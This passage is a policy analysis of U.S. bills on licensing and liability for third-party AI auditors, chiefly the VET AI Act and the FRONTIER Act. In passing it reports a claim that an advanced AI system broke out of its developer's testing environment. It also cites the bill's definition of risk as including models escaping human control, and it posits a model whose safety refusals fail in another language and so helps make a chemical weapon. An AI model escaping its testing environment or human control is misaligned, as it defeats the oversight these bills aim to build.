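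The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) approved an amended version of the bill by voice vote on July 31, a week after its introduction. Senator Maria Cantwell, who chaired the committee, reported it to the Senate on December 18. The full Senate did not vote on it, and the bill died when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### What the committee changed

The committee's most important amendment weakened the provisions on auditors. As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Validation and Evaluation for Trustworthy (VET) Artificial Intelligence Act* required NIST's own guidelines to recommend evaluators' qualifications, expertise, licensing and accountability, and its definition of a qualified evaluator referred to those recommendations. The committee struck out both passages in the marked-up version (2024), and the sponsors kept that version in 2025.

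| Provision | Introduced in July 2024 | Reintroduced in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on evaluators' qualifications | From NIST within one year, then from the advisory committee | From the advisory committee only |
| Meaning of "qualified" | Expertise in listed fields, as determined by NIST's guidelines | Expertise in listed fields |
| Advisory committee | Up to 15 members, from at least 11 kinds of organization | Up to 20 members, from at least 12 |
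| Review of the guidelines | "Periodically" | At least every two years |
| Publication | As a separate document or within other NIST guidance | As a separate document |
| Search for negative societal impact | In internal and external assurance | In external assurance |

The amendment therefore delayed the first federal advice on auditors' qualifications by up to 15 months. The committee did not explain why, since it reported the bill "without written report," according to Congress Docket's *Validation and Evaluation for Trustworthy (VET) Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). It also changed "guidelines" to "technical guidelines" throughout, so it may have wanted NIST to keep to testing methods and leave professional standards to people who know about professions. That division of labor would be reasonable if the advisory committee did not have to wait for NIST.

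The twelfth kind of organization on the advisory committee is a nonprofit association of assurance professionals. The Institute of Internal Auditors, which would fit that description, said in July 2024 that it had supplied language for the bill but did not say which parts.

### The second attempt

Hickenlooper and Capito reintroduced the bill on July 31, 2025, exactly a year after the committee vote. The text still referred to NIST's AI Safety Institute, which the administration had already renamed CAISI. Capito said in a statement that she looked forward to getting the bill "passed out of the Commerce Committee soon," much as she had in 2024.

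The committee moved more slowly this time. Democrat Elissa Slotkin and Republican Todd Young became cosponsors on February 26, 2026, according to GovInfo (2025), but the only action on record was the referral to committee. LegiScan's *US SB2615* (2025) listed the bill as pending there at the end of August 2026. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before early January 2027.

### The stricter bill approved on the same day

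On July 31, 2024, the Commerce Committee also approved S. 3312, which Republican John Thune had introduced in 2023. Hickenlooper and Capito both cosponsored it, so neither opposed all mandates for AI companies.

S. 3312 would have regulated organizations that deploy "critical-impact" AI systems, a term the bill as introduced used for certain high-risk systems in biometric identification, critical infrastructure and criminal justice. The Commerce Department would have issued testing standards, and each organization would have certified to the department that its system met them. The *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* (Bill Sponsor, 2023) would have barred an organization from making this certification if reasonable care would have revealed that it was false or misleading. The maximum penalty for a violation would have been $300,000 or twice the value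 of the AI product, whichever was greater, and the department could have banned intentional violators from deploying such systems. A lighter rule for systems that make hiring decisions would have required regular reports to the department.

The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the costs of bills, found in its *Summary Estimates of Legislation Ordered Reported* (2024) that S. 3312 would impose mandates on the private sector but the VET AI Act would not. It could not estimate how much certification would cost because nobody had written the standards yet.

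S. 3312, which also did not become law, had binding standards and penalties but let companies certify their own compliance. The VET AI Act would define outside evaluators without requiring any company to hire one. A law that required outside evaluators to check critical systems against the Commerce standards would have been stronger than either bill and closer to what NTIA had recommended.

### The arguments over a voluntary approach

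The sponsors mainly argue that no outsider verifies the claims AI companies make about their training, safety tests and risk management. Hickenlooper compares the proposed evaluators to those in the financial industry. Capito stresses that the guidelines would be voluntary and would "only help the development of systems that choose to adopt them."

The bill drew support from a broad range of groups in 2024, which probably means it would require little of anyone. The endorsers included the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for AI safety rules, and two technology trade groups, SIIA and CCIA. ITIF also praised the bill's "voluntary best practices," a few months after Hodan Omaar of its Center for Data Innovation had attacked NTIA's proposals for audits.

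Voluntary guidelines can still change what companies do if customers insist on them. A large employer could refuse to buy hiring software without external assurance, and the vendor would need an auditor. This works best when the customer is harmed by the software's mistakes. Rejected applicants do not choose the software, and an employer that is satisfied with its new hires may never ask about the people it turned away.

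Hickenlooper said in his speech that the industry cannot police itself. If so, it is odd for the bill to let each company decide whether anyone checks its work, and this is the best criticism from those who want more regulation. The Center for AI Policy said that outsiders could not tell whether companies' evaluations were complete and accurate, and that the bill "would solve this problem." It would do so only for companies that agreed to an audit and published a useful account of the results, and the companies with the most to hide would be the least likely to agree.

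Critics on the other side worry about where the guidelines might lead. R Street Institute's *The Hickenlooper AI Auditing Bill* said the bill "wisely does not mandate AI auditing," but it also examined the Commerce Department's expanding role in AI policy. The worry is plausible. In their 2024 press release, the sponsors said independent benchmarks would become more essential "as Congress moves to establish AI regulations," and Capito's office changed "regulations" to "guardrails" in its 2025 release. Brandie Nonnecke, who welcomed the bill but thought it needed work, titled her 2024 response *Mandated Third-Party AI Audits are Coming*.

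Congress would have to pass another law to turn NIST's guidelines into requirements, and opponents could fight it then. If mandatory audits are coming anyway, companies would be better off with guidelines that had already been used voluntarily for several years.

Money is a more immediate problem. According to Axios' *Hickenlooper to roll out AI auditing bill* (2024), the bill would not be expensive but would further strain an "already-strapped agency." The 2025 text authorizes no funding for the work.

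### What the bill would add to NIST's own work

NIST has begun related work without waiting for the bill. In July 2025 it published an outline for a proposed standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), as part of a project that gives standards bodies early drafts to work from. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations of language models, in which a computer scores a model's answers to a fixed set of tasks. These documents partly overlap with the guidelines the VET AI Act would require, and NIST can continue this work under its existing powers.

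More guidance on testing would help, but evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure are still "notoriously difficult" to build, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). A statutory deadline won't remove that scientific difficulty, and NIST might meet the deadline with guidelines too general to be much use.

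The bill would add more on the auditors themselves. NIST's two drafts cover how to test a system but do not settle who is qualified to test it, how independent testers must be or whether there are enough of them to hire. The bill's definition of a nonaffiliated third party, its advisory committee and its Commerce study would all address those questions, though slowly. A statute would also be harder to undo than an executive order like the one President Trump revoked.

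By 2026, other proposals in Congress gave the government a larger role. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee advanced a bill in June by Republican Jay Obernolte to put CAISI into law. In October Cantwell, by then the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, released a framework that envisioned a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). A government tester would not depend on the audited company for its next contract. Other House members preferred to keep private evaluators but have the government license them.

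## The 2026 bills that would license AI verifiers and shield them from lawsuits

In 2026 a bipartisan group in the House proposed a federal license for firms that check the most powerful AI models. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on June 4. It would have CAISI's director license private verifiers, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), and require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire one. The Illinois legislature had recently passed the only one of three similar state laws to require audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

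On July 23 Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower successor, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would put a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge of licensing, and it dropped the draft's three-year expiry date. Announcing the bill, Representative Erin Houchin said that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

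Neither bill would apply to the hiring-software vendor. Both cover frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and both deal with catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident by helping someone make or release a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping human control. Rejecting older job applicants would not meet that definition, regardless of how many were rejected.

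### Two kinds of audit

The FRONTIER Act sorts developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, including those of their affiliates.

| Developer | Gross revenue | AI development spending | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Yearly compliance audit and continuing assessment by an IVO |

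In the compliance audit, the auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own published plan for managing catastrophic risk. Facebook likewise set its own standard in the old assessments, but here the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for the plans. The auditor must have demonstrated competence and access to people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety, but needs no license. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

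An IVO has a harder job because it judges whether the plan is good enough, along with the developer's governance, monitoring and fixes. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. An IVO might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of a chemical attack, and two competent IVOs could easily disagree.

The IVO would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not withhold or soften a bad report before the government saw it. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it planned to respond, and the IVO would then have seven days to say whether the response was adequate. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could then suspend the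 model.

Without such an order, the developer decides whether to release the model. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, questioned whether AI labs should make that cost-benefit decision when they have "a strong incentive to release risky AI systems." It did credit the sponsors with including a way for the government to halt deployment. The IVO is still an improvement on the lab's private judgment because it gives the government a second opinion.

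### Getting and losing a license

An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications, its subcontractors and how it would keep its methods current. The Under Secretary could license it only after finding every element of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. The VET AI Act has no comparable test of competence. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the FRONTIER Act the most promising proposal to date for governing frontier AI risks, partly because it licenses verifiers "instead of baking detailed technical standards into law."

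The independence rules are less complete. The Under Secretary would have to write conflict-of-interest rules and make IVOs report their funding sources and check their staff and leadership for industry ties. But the bill does not define independence from the AI industry, and its explicit bans on financial interests and result-based fees appear only in the provision on yearly audits. The Under Secretary would presumably extend them to IVOs, since it would make little sense to hold the more important verifier to a lower standard.

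The Under Secretary would have to revoke a license on any of these findings:

- The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO has departed from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
- A material change has compromised its independence.
- A model it verified does not, or did not, meet the standard for acceptable risk.
- Technology has made its methods obsolete.
- It has failed to meet its other obligations under the IVO provisions.

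Under an exception to the fourth ground, an IVO could keep its license if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and the developer's failure to make that fix was to blame. The June draft had no such exception. Even in the July version, reasonable care is no defense, so an IVO that ran every sensible test and still missed the flaw would lose its license.

### What the immunity clause covers

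Section 5(q) makes an IVO immune under federal and state law from all claims for loss resulting from a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, provided it had a license at the time.

The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by "willful misconduct." The bill takes its definition from the federal law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. Under that law, recklessness is not enough; a person must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and in disregard of a risk so great that harm was highly probable. The June draft copied the vaccine law so closely that it required plaintiffs to describe misconduct relating to the "covered countermeasure administered to" the victim. The July bill removed that passage.

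The victim would also need clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard than in most civil cases. The victim could not demand the IVO's documents until the IVO had had a chance to seek dismissal and the court had ruled on any such request. An IVO that had met its legal obligations and followed all of the Under Secretary's rules and recommendations could not be guilty of willful misconduct.

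Two results are hard to defend. The owner of a destroyed power station could not sue an IVO that had knowingly approved a dangerous model, because the exception covers only death and serious injury. And an IVO could apparently face a negligence suit over an incident that injured 40 people but not over one that injured 400, because the immunity covers only catastrophes.

Fathom, the nonprofit that developed and promotes the IVO model, previously backed California's SB 813, which, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), would have shielded certified AI companies from lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act instead protects the verifier and leaves the developer open to lawsuits, which is better for victims because the developer built the model and has far more money.

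### One careless audit under three sets of rules

Suppose a very large developer promises in its published plan to test, in every language its model supports, whether the model refuses to help make chemical weapons. It runs the tests only in English. An outside auditor reads the English results, forgets to ask about the other languages and signs a favorable report. The auditor has been careless but has not lied. Someone then gets the model's help in Portuguese to make a chemical weapon and injures 200 people with it.

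If the auditor is a licensed IVO, the victims cannot sue it, because carelessness isn't willful misconduct. The FRONTIER Act doesn't fine the IVO either, since its civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day apply to developers, even though the bill also forbids IVOs from making knowing misrepresentations. The IVO would lose its license if the Under Secretary found that the model had not met the risk standard. The IVO might argue that the model's benefits still outweighed the danger, but the Under Secretary could also revoke the license because the IVO had not followed its own plan.

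If the auditor performed the yearly compliance audit, it has no immunity. The bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning outside audits, but it does not define auditors as developers, and it preserves generally applicable state law, which should include negligence law. The victims would still have to show that the auditor owed them a duty of care and that a better audit would probably have prevented the attack. Their physical injuries would help their case. Courts have been wary of making accountants pay for strangers' financial losses, but in *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969) a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in her new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal.

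An auditor following voluntary guidelines under the VET AI Act would be in much the same position, since that bill has no rule on liability.

| Auditor | Can the victims sue for negligence? | Fine under the bill | Loss of license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed IVO | No | None | Required if the Under Secretary finds that the model failed the risk standard |
| Yearly compliance auditor | Possibly, under state law | None | No license to lose |
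| Auditor following voluntary guidelines | Possibly, under state law | None | No license to lose |

The compliance auditor's legal exposure depends heavily on what the developer's plan promises. If the plan had promised tests only in English, the auditor could truthfully report that the developer had complied. Victims cannot sue the IVO, unlike the auditor, even though the IVO is supposed to notice when a plan is inadequate.

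The bill also doesn't clearly prevent one firm from serving as both IVO and compliance auditor for the same developer. The immunity covers all claims over a catastrophe involving a model that the firm assessed as an IVO, so it might protect the firm even from claims that its compliance audit was careless.

Prosecutors could probably still charge an IVO that knowingly made a false statement to the federal government, since that is already a crime and the immunity covers claims for loss. The FTC could probably still act over a deceptive certificate, as it did against ControlScan and TRUSTe. Neither would do much about a report that was honest but careless.

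### Whether verifiers need the protection

Many firms that evaluate AI are small, and a single catastrophe could cause more than $1 billion in damage. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* argues that open-ended liability discourages evaluators from entering the field and that insurers have little basis for covering them. Evaluators' conclusions can also be uncertain, and a jury might judge them more harshly after a disaster. Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, told Fathom that an outside auditor of an AI agent may have to test small components separately and then conclude that "we think it's probably safe to use."

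A shortage of IVOs would be especially damaging because very large developers would not have to hire one until a year after the Under Secretary had licensed the first IVO with capacity to take on the work. If nobody applied for a license, the duty would never begin, so there is a strong argument for giving IVOs some protection from lawsuits.

The argument for this much protection is weaker. The immunity clause shields IVOs from most of the consequences of poor work, although Fathom writes that the point "isn't to shield anyone from the consequences of shoddy work." The sponsors gave no protection to yearly compliance auditors, who could face ruinous lawsuits over the same disaster. Those lawsuits are less likely to succeed because compliance auditors have a narrower task, but if fear of ruin keeps verifiers out of the market, it should keep out some compliance auditors too.

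Immunity leaves the risk of losing its license as an IVO's main reason to be careful. A small firm that does nothing else would go out of business without its license, so the threat of lawsuits would add little. A large accounting or consulting firm could give up its IVO work and carry on with the rest of its business, so immunity removes a much bigger threat. The clause may therefore do more harm with large firms, which could afford to pay damages, than with the small firms it is most needed to attract.

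The strict revocation rule could also lead to worse reports. An IVO can keep its license by showing that it identified the problem, so it has a reason to list every weakness it can imagine. The Under Secretary might then have trouble finding the important warning in a long list. The requirement to recommend adequate fixes would discourage this somewhat, since each warning would need one.

The value of a license also depends on the office that issues it. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contrasts the Under Secretary's long list of duties with the single sentence that defines the position. The criticism is fair. The June draft authorized $100 million a year for CAISI through 2029, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, and allowed it to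 charge IVOs fees. The July bill authorizes no money for licensing, and its only fee pays for a registry of developers. An understaffed office might not discover that an IVO is careless until after a catastrophe.

As a compromise, Congress could cap the damages an IVO owes for negligence, require insurance up to the cap, and remove the cap for recklessness. Small firms would know the most they could owe for negligence, and victims could still sue over a careless audit.

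### Who should choose the verifier

The FRONTIER Act lets each developer choose its IVO. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls this a key design flaw of such proposals, because verifiers that developers select and pay have a financial reason to be lenient. A license keeps out the worst firms, but a developer could still pick the most lenient of the rest. Anthropic's policy framework includes safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Fathom, the main promoter of the IVO model, supports mandatory verification for catastrophic risks but concedes that a competitive marketplace fits voluntary verification more naturally.

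The alternative in AI Frontiers is to make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer that overlooked a dangerous flaw would have to pay for some of the damage, so it would have a financial reason to look hard. The Institute for Law and AI, a research organization, points out that car insurers already reduce risk through safety training and devices that monitor driving. But CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether claimed safeguards exist, and that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. An insurer's incentive would also stop at the policy limit, which could be far below the cost of a catastrophe. Insurance is a promising addition to licensing but isn't ready to replace it.

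The other main alternative would take the choice of auditor away from the developer. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, fund them with industry fees and assign them to audits. This would help with a problem described in Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, which is that many assessors are small and could become financially dependent on the companies they assess.

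Because the fees would be opt-in, the most reluctant developers might stay out. The FRONTIER Act already has a mandatory requirement, and Congress could combine it with the fees by having the Under Secretary assign an IVO to each very large developer and collect the fee. It would also need to judge the quality of the IVOs' work, because an auditor with guaranteed assignments can become lazy.

None of these arrangements guarantees that auditors will examine the right things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people." It cites a 2021 New York City law on audits of hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

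### Government testing and the bill's prospects

In the week of the June draft, President Trump signed an executive order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). The order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it stated that it created no licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) still calls the result a licensing system in practice.

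Early government access could provide a check on IVOs. If government testers found the Portuguese flaw after an IVO had approved the model, the Under Secretary would have grounds to revoke the IVO's license before anyone got hurt. Senator Cantwell's October framework, which includes a federal role in testing, could have the same benefit. Early access would not replace IVOs, which would also monitor models after release and examine those that developers use only internally.

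The FRONTIER Act would also make the commerce secretary's emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

The bill has opponents in both parties. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours, according to DLA Piper. Republican Chip Roy called federal preemption of state laws a "non-starter," according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July bill's preemption clause is narrower but still targets frontier-safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Illinois could therefore lose its audit requirement.

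As of early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed only the bill's introduction and its referral to two House committees. Like the VET AI Act, the bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before early January 2027.
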